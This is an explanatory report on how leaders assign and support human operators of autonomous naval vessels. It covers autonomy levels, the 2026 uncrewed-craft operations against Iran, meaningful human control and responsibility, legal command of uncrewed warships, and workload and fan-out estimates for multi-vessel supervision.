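# Assigning operators to autonomous military vessels: the operational, technical and environmental factors

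## What operators of autonomous naval vessels do

An autonomous naval vessel is a surface or underwater craft that can carry out some or all of its tasks for a time without human input. Many such vessels are also uncrewed, meaning that nobody is aboard. The operator is the person on duty at a remote operation centre, which may be a building ashore or a compartment on a crewed ship. Much of the operator's job is supervisory control, which means setting goals for the vessel, monitoring its automation and intervening when necessary, instead of steering continuously. The assigning leader is the officer who assigns a person to this work for a given task and period.

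That decision began to have wartime consequences in 2026, when US forces in the conflict with Iran used uncrewed craft to patrol, clear mines, pick up a downed helicopter crew and attack a naval base. One type of boat did the last two jobs within five weeks, so a leader assigning operators can get only a rough idea of their work from the name of the vessel.

### Kinds of vessel

Small, fast boats do most of the patrol and attack work. The US Navy's Corsair, made by the Texas company Saronic, is 24 feet long. According to the maker's figures in DefenseScoop's *Autonomous Corsair maritime drone rescues US military pilots after crash near Oman* (2026), it can exceed 35 knots and carry 1,000 pounds over 1,000 nautical miles, and its sensors cover all directions by day and night. At 35 knots a boat travels about 18 metres a second, which leaves an operator little time to correct a mistake near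 other traffic.

Medium ships can sail with a fleet and are too large for another ship to carry. *US Navy deploys USV with Carrier Strike Group for first time* (Naval Today, 2026) describes Seahawk, a prototype from the US defence company Leidos, as a three-hulled composite vessel that displaces 145 long tons fully loaded. Its designers reworked the mechanical and electrical systems to run for months without a crew or routine maintenance. The operator has no engineer aboard to repair a failed pump. *Navy Orders 30 Drone Ships* (Trevithick, 2026) reported the US Navy's order for more such ships in September.

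Mine-hunting craft search the seabed with sonar, and some also destroy the mines they find. In 2026, the US Navy used uncrewed underwater vehicles to clear mines from the Strait of Hormuz. The Maritime Executive's *Unmanned Vessel Deploys With Carrier Strike Group for the First Time* (2026) reports that experienced analysts had suggested early in the conflict that nobody could remove the mines without first dealing with Iran's threats to surface ships. Underwater vehicles let the Navy keep its minesweeping crews out of range.

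Long-endurance craft are slow but can stay at sea for months. ABC News' *Unmanned drone boat rescues 2 US crew members after helicopter downed* (2026) lists Saildrone, a surface craft that moves mainly by wind, among the vessels in US service in the Middle East. Underwater gliders give up even more speed for endurance. They sink and rise by changing their buoyancy, and their wings turn that motion into slow forward travel. Radio hardly penetrates seawater, so a glider's operator usually waits for it to surface before reading its data or changing its orders.

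### The operator's roles

In remote steering, a person sets course and speed directly over a data link, using camera pictures, radar and a chart. When operators supervise navigation instead, the vessel steers itself. Seahawk, for example, can follow waypoints, avoid collisions in line with international rules, and steer around "Keep Out Zones". The operator chooses the waypoints, draws the zones and checks that the ship's manoeuvres make sense to other mariners nearby.

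A third role is running the sensors and interpreting their data. In the Gulf, software already does part of this by analysing patterns of behaviour for commanders and crewed ships, but someone still has to decide whether a fishing boat on an odd course is smuggling, laying mines or fishing. The last role, authorising force, carries the heaviest responsibility. The demand for meaningful human control matters most here, meaning that people must understand, influence and answer for what the system does.

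For a single vessel, the same person should supervise navigation and steer remotely, since whoever has been following the voyage is best placed to take the helm. This works badly across several vessels, because steering one continuously leaves no attention for the rest. A navigator can also run the sensors on a quiet passage, but the leader should split the two jobs when traffic thickens or when building the sensor picture becomes the purpose of the mission, because both then need the operator's attention at the same time. Separating the authority to use force from sensor operation lets the commander who approves an attack check someone else's identification of the target rather than their own.

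Civilian shipping similarly separates keeping watch from overall responsibility. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, adopted a non-mandatory code for autonomous cargo ships in May 2026. The master keeps overall responsibility at all times under the code, even from ashore, according to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026). The UK Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *Remote Operator Training and Certification Pilot Framework*, a voluntary civilian scheme, has a separate role description for remote operators who keep watch.

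### Levels of autonomy

Three phrases describe how involved an operator is. An operator "in the loop" takes part in each decision, and the machine waits for them before acting. An operator "on the loop" watches while the machine acts, and can interrupt. An operator "out of the loop" has no part in the process for the time being. Journalists and manufacturers use the phrases loosely. TWZ's *This Is The Corsair Drone Boat That Plucked The Downed Apache Crew* describes human operators as "in the loop" by data link, but in the same article Saronic describes the boat as executing a mission "with minimal human interaction", which is closer to "on the loop". A leader should therefore ask which actions require the operator's approval.

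Numbered scales are meant to be more exact. The International Maritime Organization's scale has four degrees of autonomy, as described by the shipping news site gCaptain (2026). At the first degree, seafarers aboard use automated decision support. At the second, people elsewhere operate the ship, but seafarers are still available on board. At the third, the ship is operated remotely with nobody aboard. At the fourth, the ship's systems determine its actions without human direction. The second and third degrees differ only in whether anyone is aboard, which matters a great deal for firefighting but less for deciding how attentive a remote operator must be.

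A scale from the car industry is more useful for that purpose. In *Perils of the Human Operator in Maritime Autonomous Systems*, Frizell and Weir (2024) adapted it to a highly automated warship that still has some crew.

| Level | Who has control | What the operator does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Operator | Performs the task with alerts and information from the automation |
| 1 | Operator | Performs the task while automation manages minor elements |
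| 2 | Operator | Stays in control while automation manages significant elements |
| 3 | Automation | Monitors, ready to step in |
| 4 | Automation, in selected environments | Takes no part until the automation reaches its limits |
| 5 | Automation, in all environments | Nothing |

The operator is in the loop at levels 0 to 2, on the loop at level 3, and out of the loop at level 4 while the automation has control. The "selected environments" of level 4 correspond to a vessel's operating envelope, the conditions in which its automation is approved to act without help.

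A vessel moves up and down this scale during a voyage as its surroundings and task change. For example, an operator might steer a medium ship out of a crowded harbour by remote control, at level 1 or 2. In open water the ship follows its waypoints and avoids the occasional freighter by itself, at level 3 if the operator must keep watching and at level 4 if not. A person takes a direct part again when the ship approaches a destroyer to refuel. If the main data link fails, Seahawk can switch to another communications path. If every path failed, a ship of this kind would have only its automation, whatever level was planned.

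Operators may also have reason to change the level of autonomy deliberately. In *Human Autonomy Teaming in Naval C2*, a paper on naval command and control from the UK defence ministry's research laboratory, Tate and Cooke propose that the division of work between operator and machine should vary with workload, threat and trust in the automation. They suggest that operators may need to take manual control in peacetime, even when the machine could manage, to keep up their experience and learn the machine's limits. Their project simulated a crewed warship's command team, but the same reasoning applies to uncrewed vessels.

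The level can also differ between functions at the same time. A patrol boat may navigate at level 4 while its weapon stays at level 0. Frizell and Weir therefore reject a single number for a whole warship, though they allow that one might suit smaller vessels. Even on a smaller vessel, a single number would mislead a leader assigning operators, who needs to know what the operator must do for each function.

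Frizell and Weir also conclude that designers should avoid levels 3 and 4 wherever they can. They argue that automation tends to fail quickly and in the most complicated situations, when a person who has been watching or doing something else is least ready to take over. They would either keep the operator in control or give the machine a complete task and accept its occasional failures. The second option looks plausible for a cheap boat on a one-way attack, but much less so in a busy strait, where a failure may damage someone else's ship. Tate and Cooke would still allow the level to change, but want a clear policy for changing it so that operators are always certain of their responsibilities. Supervisory control of today's uncrewed vessels is mostly at levels 3 and 4. The leader who assigns operators cannot redesign the boat, and so has to choose and support an operator for the arrangement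 that Frizell and Weir distrust.

### Dividing a mine hunt between people and machines

Allocation of function means deciding which tasks go to people and which to machines. Frizell and Weir start from a list that the psychologist Paul Fitts published in 1951. Fitts thought people were better at noticing faint sights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising and exercising judgement. He thought machines were better at responding quickly and precisely, repeating tasks, reasoning deductively and doing many things at once. Frizell and Weir consider the list still broadly true, and stress that people are bad at monitoring repetitive processes for long periods.

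In a mine hunt, for example, an uncrewed underwater vehicle sweeps the seabed with sonar in parallel lanes, a repetitive and precise job that suits a machine. Software can then compare the sonar images with known mine shapes and mark the likely ones. But rocks, oil drums and lost anchors can look like mines, and an enemy may disguise a mine as any of them, so a person should judge what each marked object is, if necessary after sending the vehicle back for a closer look. A person also authorises the charge that the machine places to destroy the mine.

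People are poor at watching raw sonar images for hours, so nobody should have to do it in case the software misses something. But an analyst who sees only the objects the software has marked cannot catch a mine it left unmarked. A second sweep from another angle, or a check on a sample of the unmarked images, would close some of this gap. This matters because, as Tate and Cooke point out, naval vessels seldom repeat the same task in the same conditions, which limits the data available for training such software, especially for high-threat situations.

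The other difficulty is deciding where the task ends. The vehicle may follow lanes without human help, but clearing a channel also includes launching and recovering the vehicle, repeating lanes that gave poor data and declaring the route safe. Frizell and Weir warn that drawing too narrow a boundary around the automated part can hide the need for a skilled and engaged operator. A leader who counts only the lane-following will assign too few people.

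### Autonomous vessels at sea in 2026

The Pentagon first confirmed its use of uncrewed boats in an active conflict in March 2026. *Exclusive-US deploys uncrewed drone boats in conflict with Iran* (Jeans, 2026) reported that the Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft, a speedboat about five metres long, had logged over 450 hours and 2,200 nautical miles on patrol. Its average speed was therefore about five knots, so its operators probably spent most of their time patrolling slowly. One of these boats had previously collided with another boat at speed during a military test, and a source told Jeans that another had become inoperable in a failed test in the Middle East weeks before.

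The Corsair arrived in the region in late March with Task Force 59, the US Navy unit in Bahrain that introduces uncrewed craft and AI to the fleet. Around 3 a.m. local time on 9 June, an Army Apache helicopter went down off Oman. Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East, sent a Corsair because of its "proximity and capability", according to MarineLink's *US Navy Drone Rescues Apache Helicopter Crew* (2026). The boat found the two aviators. They climbed aboard, and it carried them to another spot on the water, where a helicopter hoisted them up. The rescue took about two hours. Captain Tim Hawkins, Central Command's spokesman, said the force had practised the scenario in exercises, "but not quite necessarily like this".

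Hawkins named the boat and the unit but did not say who steered the final approach to the two people in dark water. Although the rescue is good evidence of what a boat and its operators can do together, it is weak evidence of what the automation can do alone. The rescue also depended on the survivors being able to board the boat. Stars and Stripes (2026) noted that robotic craft are of limited use to severely injured people when no medic is present.

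On 12 July three Corsairs struck a submarine and ship maintenance facility at Iran's Bandar Abbas naval base, the first time US forces had used sea drones in combat. An operator trained to use the boat for patrol or rescue would have known its controls, but an attack also involves targets, rules for the use of force and a vessel that will not return. Task Force 59 has relied mostly on drones that contractors, rather than sailors, own and operate, according to Nextgov's *In apparent first, Navy drone boat rescues helicopter crew downed at sea* (2026). A leader who uses such drones needs to establish early who employs the operator and who may give them orders.

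The first deployment of a medium uncrewed ship with a US carrier strike group followed in the autumn. Acting Navy Secretary Hung Cao announced on 14 October that the *Theodore Roosevelt* group had deployed with one on 8 October, though Naval Today dates the group's departure from San Diego to late September. Vincent (2026), in *US Navy deploys unmanned maritime drone to support carrier strike group*, reports that the Navy declined to name the model when asked. Leidos had already identified it as Seahawk, and in September the Navy had released pictures of Seahawk practising refuelling astern of the destroyer *Chafee*. Cao invited his audience to imagine "having more guns out there", but Leidos had delivered the ship unarmed in 2021, with surveillance equipment and a sonar for tracking submarines, and the Navy has released no details of its current equipment. Seck (2026), in *US Navy wants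 more visible role for drone boats*, observed that key questions remained about how the Navy plans to use its uncrewed boats. Until the Navy settles them, leaders will be assigning operators to jobs whose duties are still changing.

### What the assigning leader weighs

The factors in assigning operators fall into three groups. Operational factors are the mission, the number of vessels each operator supervises, the length of the watch and the rest before it. Technical factors include the data link and its delays, the displays and controls, and the reliability of the automation. Environmental factors include waves, traffic and enemy action around the vessel, and noise, heat and motion at the operator's desk. Personal qualities such as skill, recent practice and alertness matter in all three groups, and the US Navy now has an enlisted specialty in robotics to develop some of these qualities.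 A change in one group can make a sound judgement about another wrong. For example, an operator who manages three boats comfortably on a calm night may be unable to manage two once the link slows and fishing traffic appears.

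## What meaningful human control asks of the person assigned

The phrase "meaningful human control" entered the debate on autonomous weapons in 2013. Richard Moyes of Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons, used it to ask the UK government for rules that would keep people in control of each attack. Governments, engineers and philosophers adopted the phrase without agreeing on what it meant. On any reading, control is a relation between a machine and particular people, and the leader who assigns an operator chooses one of those people.

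### What the operator needs

*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) identifies four elements that definitions of meaningful human control tend to share. Operators have enough training and experience to make informed decisions, and the system gives them clear and reliable information. They can change its settings, switch it off or stop it from engaging a target, and they have time to understand the situation first. Engineers have tested the system until its behaviour is predictable. An accountability framework covers the system's whole life, from design to retirement.

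An assigning leader can do little about the testing. The other elements require knowledge, time, power to intervene and acceptance of responsibility, which a leader can check for a particular person and task. The operator needs knowledge of both the vessel and its surroundings, for example that the boat's camera loses small wooden craft in glare and that the local fishing fleet leaves harbour at four in the morning. Power to intervene requires a working stop command and the authority to use it. Operators who must wake an officer for permission lack that authority, even if the data link is good.

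Acceptance of responsibility is harder to define, because navies order people to their posts. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023), an earlier paper with the same main title, holds that people are not morally responsible for a decision if they were coerced into it, if they could not have foreseen the outcome, or if circumstances left them incapable of deciding. Accepting responsibility must therefore mean more than obeying an order to take up a post. At a minimum, operators should be told before the watch what they will be responsible for, and be able to report without penalty that they cannot take it on.

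Assigning an operator does not by itself provide control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, point out that a person "in the loop" may be able to influence only the least important parts of a process, or may have too little information to do more than press a button when a light comes on. Even someone whose actions make a real difference may misunderstand what the machine can do, or may lack the mental capacity to respond well at that moment. An exhausted operator would lack that capacity even with perfect controls.

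### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven build their account on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of free will, in which people are responsible for an action when the mental process behind it responds to reasons and is their own. A severe phobia can stop someone from responding to reasons, and brainwashing can make a process no longer the person's own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an autonomous machine as part of the process through which people act, and derive two conditions it must meet.

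The first condition is tracking. The system has to respond to the moral reasons of the relevant people and to the relevant facts around it, so that it would behave differently if those reasons or facts were different. One example of failure is software that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but had learned to look for snow in the background. A patrol boat whose software recognised attackers by their speed could make a similar mistake with a pilot boat hurrying to a tanker. The reasons can belong to someone other than the operator. A boat that does not carry out an operator's order because it breaks the rules of engagement may still be tracking the reasons of the people who wrote the rules.

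The second condition, tracing, is that people can trace what the system does back to at least one person, somewhere in its design or use, who properly understood it and the moral stakes. That person can be responsible because of an earlier choice. Drunk drivers may be unable to control the car when they crash, but they were able to decide whether to drink. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply the same idea to pilots and automatic collision avoidance. Before a flight, pilots should check, or have others check for them, that the system will let them do their duty. Pilots who skip the check and then find that the system prevents them from doing their duty are responsible for the result. If they could not have discovered the problem, responsibility may pass to the people who designed, built or maintained the aircraft.

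Tracing depends on who is assigned the watch, whereas the vessel's software tracks reasons equally well or badly whoever is at the desk. If the operator does not understand the vessel, an investigator has to look for someone else who did. There may be no such person if the leader assumed that the operator understood and the operator assumed that the designers had taken care of it. A leader who knowingly assigns an untrained or exhausted person resembles the driver who chose to drink. Before taking over, operators at a remote operation centre should do the equivalent of the pilot's check by reading the list of known faults, testing the link and trying the stop command. The leader has to leave time for this in the schedule.

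### The official wordings

The US Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, refers to commanders and operators exercising "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department issued it in 2012 and revised it in January 2023, and an official quoted by the department called the revision "a clarification, not a major change". Wood (2026) picks out three requirements from the 2023 text. The weapon must be readily understandable to trained operators, give transparent feedback on its status, and have clear procedures for them to activate and deactivate its functions. A well-designed weapon can therefore fall short of the policy's aim if the leader assigns someone without the training.

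The United Nations expert group on lethal autonomous weapons now uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Its 2025 draft text adds that a weapon's effects must be adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to those responsible for using it, and that it must operate under a responsible chain of command. Hepworth and colleagues read the new phrase as a move away from meaningful human control. Wood thinks some states found the old phrase too political, but that the idea behind it survives. The draft's language about traceability and responsibility supports Wood's view.

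The two official wordings differ mainly in the word "control". A commander can exercise judgement before launch and have no further part in what happens, whereas "control" more naturally suggests some influence over the weapon after launch. But a leader can't work out from "appropriate" or "context-appropriate" how many seconds an operator needs or how many vessels are too many.

The American wording may also change. On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite the directive within 90 days, by early September, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defence secretary to ask how he would reduce the risks if the revision sped up fielding, compressed testing or limited the judgement of commanders and operators (Gallego, 2026). The revision was still pending in late July,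 when *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) noted that some weapons the military fields as semi-autonomous could run fully autonomously and are restricted only by policy. The operator is the only safeguard that keeps such a weapon semi-autonomous in practice. Leaders should confirm which version of the directive is in force before they rely on its wording.

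### Blame without control

Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for the position of a person who is blamed for a failure they had little power to prevent. Just as the front of a car crumples to protect the people inside, the nearest human takes the blame and protects the reputation of the machine and its makers. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a self-driving car that suddenly hands control to its driver in difficult traffic. The driver was never really in control, because the design allowed too little time and awareness to intervene. Devitt calls a soldier in this position a "cooked apple", as distinct from a bad one.

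Suppose a leader gives one trained and rested operator ten patrol boats, running at 35 knots through a strait with fishing traffic. If the operator divides attention equally, each boat gets six seconds a minute and travels almost a kilometre unwatched in the other 54. One night, while the operator is dealing with another boat, a patrol boat hits a fishing vessel ten seconds after the patrol boat's software raised an alarm. An investigator will find a qualified operator, a working stop command and an alarm in the log, so on paper the operator was in control.

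The operator knew the boats well but could not know the situation around each one, and had no time to learn it after the alarm. The stop command worked, but it was useful only if the operator was already watching the right boat. Accepting responsibility beforehand does not make the operator responsible, because nobody could have performed the duty. By the logic of tracing, responsibility passes to the leader who chose ten boats, the commander who approved that speed in that strait, and perhaps the developers who allowed the alarm to come so late. This would be different if the operator had ignored an alarm that left enough time to act, or had concealed being unfit for the watch.

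Reducing the operator's workload by assigning fewer vessels would not be enough here, because an operator with a single boat might also fail to understand an alarm and act on it within ten seconds. Van Diggelen and colleagues distinguish real-time control, exercised as a problem arises, from prior control, exercised beforehand. Prior control allows more time to think but relies on older information. They recommend making moral decisions as early as possible and keeping real-time control for late adjustments. For the ten boats, that could mean a low speed limit near other craft and a ban on entering the fishing grounds, both set before departure.

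### Is control workable at sea?

In *The Limits of Meaningful Human Control of AI in the Maritime Domain*, Albrecht, Braun and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at the German Aerospace Center, argue that such control is unworkable in some maritime uses. Bandwidth at sea is low. Underwater, where radio hardly works, cables limit a vehicle's range and acoustic messages arrive late. An operator ashore also misses unusual vibrations or engine sounds that would alert a sailor on board.

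Better technology could solve part of this, but Albrecht and colleagues also object on principle. Navies want autonomy because it is fast and removes people from danger, and they lose some of that benefit whenever the machine has to wait for a person. If they put the machine's performance first, the operator comes under pressure to approve whatever it proposes (rubber-stamping). Even experts with plenty of time may give the machine's output too much weight, against their own better judgement (automation bias).

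Albrecht and colleagues conclude that full autonomy is unjustifiable where responsibility is essential, as with weapons. In such cases, they would use software that advises people or takes over the parts of the work that are not ethically critical. They would accept looser oversight where the stakes are lower and developers can show that the system is safe enough. By this standard, an armed boat needs an operator close to each decision, but an underwater glider measuring salinity does not.

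Their argument depends on the premise that control requires a person close to each decision. Wood rejects this premise because it would rule out missile defences that militaries have used for decades and that must often fire without waiting for approval. Wood argues that people can control a weapon by setting limits before they release it. For example, if an anti-tank weapon can tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers, its users can keep it away from farms and building sites, or launch it at night when the farmers are at home. They can also restrict its range, payload, running time and types of target.

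Limits of this kind suit an attack on a fixed naval base better than a patrol in a busy strait, where fishing boats may have moved into water that was empty yesterday. Wood accepts that precautions must grow as the weapon operates further away and for longer, and assumes that its users act in good faith. He also sets a low bar for control, since he holds that someone who fires a gun blindly into the air still has meaningful control of it and is using it negligently. A leader assigning an operator needs more than that from them. But if Wood is right that limits can provide control, the planner who sets them the day before may need knowledge and time the most, and the leader should choose the planner as carefully as the operator on watch.

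### Command in place of control

Hepworth and colleagues go further and want to replace meaningful human control with meaningful human command. They think that demanding control leads to micromanagement, loses the speed of autonomous systems, and relies on data links that an enemy will attack. They base their proposal on mission command, in which commanders in many Western forces tell subordinates what to achieve and why, set limits, and let them decide how.

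One example is a fictional ground vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander chooses a route, puts concealment before speed, and tells the vehicle to report with a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5% to the journey time. A fallen tree forces a detour of 7%. The vehicle tries to report but has no signal, so it takes the detour. The commander approves the detour when the message arrives, and the soldier reaches the hospital.

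The story shows how command could survive a lost link, but also the weakness of the idea. The vehicle was already partway through the detour when the commander approved it, and the order included no instructions for what to do if the report failed to get through. If the vehicle had met an ambush before the approval came, it would have been unclear whether the commander had authorised the detour. Hepworth and colleagues would hold the military unit accountable through its established rules and norms, rather than rely on one individual's ability to override the machine. That fits the way armed forces work, but it can leave open the tracing question of who in the unit understood what the vehicle would do.

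Command also requires less skill at steering and more at writing clear intentions and limits. Hepworth and colleagues say that commanders would need realistic training with the machine to learn its limitations. The orders for an uncrewed vessel should state at least what it does when it loses contact and which limits it may never exceed, even then.

### Deciding before the mission

Devitt proposes a more formal approach, in which a commander would work through the decisions before the mission and sign an advance control directive. Devitt proposes this because some missions are too fast for anyone to follow and others are too slow for anyone to keep watching. Instructors could use simulation to slow a fast engagement until the commander can reason about each step, or to compress months of undersea surveillance into a session that holds a person's attention. The directive would record the vessel's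 capabilities and weaknesses, the conditions and missions it covers, the commander's goals and attitude to risk, and who is responsible for what. It should also address inaction. For example, Devitt asks whether an autonomous vessel should help a stranded vessel nearby if doing so would reveal its own position.

The model is the advance care directive, in which patients state the treatment they would want if they could no longer decide. Devitt concedes that although such directives have helped in some settings, for example with dementia patients, there is much evidence that they fail to affect the outcomes that matter. Conditions near the end of life change quickly, and few conversations go deep enough to cover what may happen. Devitt warns that anyone planning for autonomous systems in a confusing conflict should take these failures seriously.

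She replies that a vessel, unlike a patient, will not change its mind about the agreement, and that a navy can restrict it to a few functions for which planning works. This only partly answers the objection, because medical directives also fail when circumstances change, as they do at sea. The directive looks most useful for a narrow task in a well-understood place, with an operator who can step in. Devitt describes such an arrangement on the Bluebottle, an Australian surveillance craft that sails itself but switches to remote operation when it needs to avoid a collision.

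In the medical comparison, a patient's directive loses validity if the doctors gave misleading or incomplete information, and courts give it more weight if the patient discussed it at length with experts. Similarly, a commander who signs a directive without hearing how the vessel failed in trials has not made an informed decision, and neither has an operator who takes over a vessel without reading its directive.

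### Who commands an uncrewed warship

Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a warship belongs to a state's armed forces, bears external marks of its nationality, has a commissioned officer in command, and has a crew under armed forces discipline. Warship status carries the right to take part in hostilities, for example by launching strikes, boarding other ships or enforcing a blockade. According to the US Navy's handbook on the law of naval operations, neither the commanding officer nor the crew has to be physically on board.

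Cheema and Sarandinaki (2024), two US Navy lawyers writing in a personal capacity, defend this position in *The Warship's Remote Operator*. They argue that the rules on command and crew, which date from a 1907 Hague convention, exist to keep a warship under state oversight and military discipline, and that remote command can achieve this. Other commentators find it difficult to stretch the rules this far and would create a new legal category. Cheema and Sarandinaki acknowledge that the classification may matter less where the law already allows navies to use military devices that are not warships. A small boat on a one-way attack might be an example.

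A naval vessel with a civilian master is normally an auxiliary, which may refuel or resupply warships but has no right to attack. Two of the US Navy's uncrewed prototypes, *Ranger* and *Mariner*, reportedly sailed the Pacific in 2023 with a civilian master on the bridge and a large red button that returned the ship to manual control. Cheema and Sarandinaki think the button makes it harder to argue that a distant naval officer was in full command. The contractors who operate drones for the US Navy's task force in Bahrain could raise the same difficulty ashore. Before a vessel is moved from surveillance to combat, a commissioned officer should be in command of it and its operators should be under military discipline.

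The International Maritime Organization's code for cargo ships keeps the master responsible even when ashore. One of its working groups had agreed in 2023 that the master should also have the means to intervene, and may be responsible for several ships at once. Cheema and Sarandinaki say that the master of a fully autonomous vessel is whoever the state appoints. Appointing a master ensures that somebody is legally responsible, but not that the person has time to act.

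### Dividing the responsibility

Cheema and Sarandinaki conclude that the remote operator is responsible for violations of international law "no matter how attenuated" her control is. Taken literally, this would put the operator of the ten boats in the moral crumple zone. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity, and that blaming someone who lacked them is unfair and may fail in court. The two positions are easier to reconcile if Cheema and Sarandinaki's "operator" means the person the state has put in command. A commander can answer for a vessel as a captain answers for a ship that runs aground while the captain is asleep, but a sailor on watch should answer only for what a person in that position could have known and done.

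| Person | Decides | Answers for |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | When and how to intervene during the watch | Checking the system beforehand, acting on what the screen showed in the time available, and reporting when the task becomes unmanageable |
| Assigning leader | Who takes the watch, for how long and with how many vessels | The match between the person and the task, including any warning that the operator gave |
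| Commander | Whether to send the vessels, within what limits, and when to use force | The mission, the orders and any advance directive |

One officer may hold two of these roles. Designers and contractors answer for faults that nobody in the chain could have found. Van Diggelen and colleagues cite an analysis that divides the decisions behind an attack into 24 stages, from going to war to carrying out the strike. With so many people involved, each can believe that someone else had control. The leader can prevent some of this by recording, when making each assignment, who has command, who operates which vessels, what limits apply, and what doubts the operator raised.

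## Workload and how many vessels one operator can supervise

The span of control, the number of vessels one operator supervises at once, depends on the workload each vessel creates. Workload is the demand a task makes relative to the attention and time the operator has, so the same boat can be a light load for a practised operator and a heavy one for a novice. Ten fast boats in a busy strait are plainly too many for one operator, but it is harder to say whether three, four or five would be acceptable, or how many the same person could manage on an empty sea.

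Most of the research concerns uncrewed aircraft in simulators. A little comes from civilian ships, and very little from naval boats.

### Measuring workload

The most common way to measure workload is to ask the operator. NASA's Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, is a questionnaire on which people rate the mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort and frustration of a task, and how well they think they did. It is cheap and can reveal strain that an observer would miss. But people normally fill it in afterwards, and Lee, Kolling and Lewis point out in *Workload Modeling using Time Windows and Utilization in an Air Traffic Control Task* that such ratings describe a whole session rather than any moment in it. An hour with five frantic minutes may score the same as an hour of steady work, even though a collision is most likely during those five minutes.

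Researchers have relied heavily on these ratings. ASSURE's *Establish Pilot Proficiency Requirements* (2022), a report by a university alliance for the US aviation regulator, reviewed about 100 papers, mostly on people supervising several uncrewed aircraft. NASA-TLX was among the most frequently used measures, while very few studies counted safety outcomes such as collisions or lost aircraft.

A secondary task measures spare attention more directly. The operator gets a small extra job, and slower or poorer answers suggest that the main job is taking more of their attention. Cummings, in *The Need for Command and Control Instant Message Adaptive Interfaces*, put questions to operators through a chat window in a simulation of the US Navy's Tactical Tomahawk missile. Navy ships already used chat, so the questions felt like part of the work. The weakness is that answering also takes attention.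 An operator who sensibly ignores a message until the vessel is safe will look more overloaded than one who answers promptly and neglects the vessel.

Physiological signals can be used to measure workload without interrupting the operator. Sensors on the scalp can record the brain's electrical activity or use light to measure the oxygen in its blood. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) includes both in a set of measures for remote ship operators, and proposes displays that adjust their explanations to the operator's state. Such signals are continuous but hard to interpret, because a racing heart may reflect a difficult decision, a hot room or fear.

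The simplest measure of workload for a leader to use is utilisation, the share of an operator's time spent on tasks that need attention. An observer with a stopwatch can estimate it, and a planner can calculate it before a mission. But it doesn't account for difficulty, so three minutes spent deciding whether a contact is hostile count the same as three minutes spent moving waypoints.

### Fan-out and utilisation

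Fan-out is an estimate of how many vehicles one person can control. Its usual form is:

fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

Neglect time is how long the operator can leave a vessel alone before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to restore that performance. Dividing neglect time by interaction time gives the number of other vessels the operator can attend to before the first needs help again. Adding one, for the first vessel, gives the total number the operator can supervise.

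If a patrol boat needs three minutes of attention in every twenty, its neglect time is 17 minutes and its interaction time is three minutes. The fan-out is therefore 17 ÷ 3 + 1, or about 6.7, so in theory one operator could supervise six such boats.

The idea of fan-out comes from Olsen and Wood, who tested it with simulated robots in a search task. According to *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014), they found that the benefit of adding robots levelled off at about eight, and suspected that this number depended heavily on the task. *FleetScape* (2026), a study of drone inspection, shows why. Its pilots needed only about five seconds to assess the situation before sending a charged drone off again, but about 38 seconds to take manual control after a collision warning or loss of satellite positioning, and 51 seconds to plan a new route. Each drone needed attention about every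 263 seconds. These figures imply a fan-out of roughly ten, but a day with many collision warnings and few routine take-offs would make it much lower.

Utilisation uses the same information in a different form:

utilisation = number of vessels × interventions per vessel per hour × time per intervention

The patrol boat needs three interventions an hour of three minutes each, which is nine minutes, or 15% of the operator's time. Four boats take 60%, five take 75% and six take 90%, but a seventh would bring the total to 105%. Fan-out is therefore the number of vessels at which the operator is busy all the time. Because it leaves no time for radio calls, written reports or breaks, leaders should plan for fewer vessels.

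### Waiting and switching

Even as a ceiling, the simple fan-out is too high, because it includes no time in which a vessel needs help and is not getting it. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, describe three ways in which a vehicle waits. It waits while the operator works out what is wrong and enters a command, which is already part of the interaction time. It may also wait in a queue while the operator helps another vehicle, or wait because the operator has not noticed the problem. Cummings and Mitchell add the last two delays to the interaction time:

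fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If help reaches each patrol boat two minutes late on average, the result falls from 6.7 to 17 ÷ 5 + 1, or 4.4. The operator could then manage four boats instead of six, even though each boat would be no more demanding than before.

To measure the delays, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people, nine of them officers or officer cadets, each supervise four simulated aircraft attacking air defences. Each person used one of four displays, ranging from a plain table of times to software that automatically armed and fired weapons unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds. Everyone did one half-hour session with seven unexpected changes of plan and another with 13.

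Waits in queues averaged 35 seconds, while waits caused by the operator failing to notice a problem averaged 264 seconds. Unnoticed problems accounted for 63% of all waiting in the quieter session and 72% in the busier one. When Cummings and Mitchell included the waits, predicted capacity in the busier session fell by 36% to 67%, depending on the display. The 36% fall was for the most automated display, so even extensive automation did not remove the problem.

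One of the other displays was designed to forecast busy periods and recommend schedule changes. Its users became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they lost track of the aircraft, and longer queues built up. A leader should not assume that a planning aid lets an operator handle more vessels until someone has tested it with operators under pressure.

The percentages are rough because only three people used each display. Applying them to the patrol boats, purely as an illustration, would reduce a fan-out of 6.7 to between 2.2 and 4.3.

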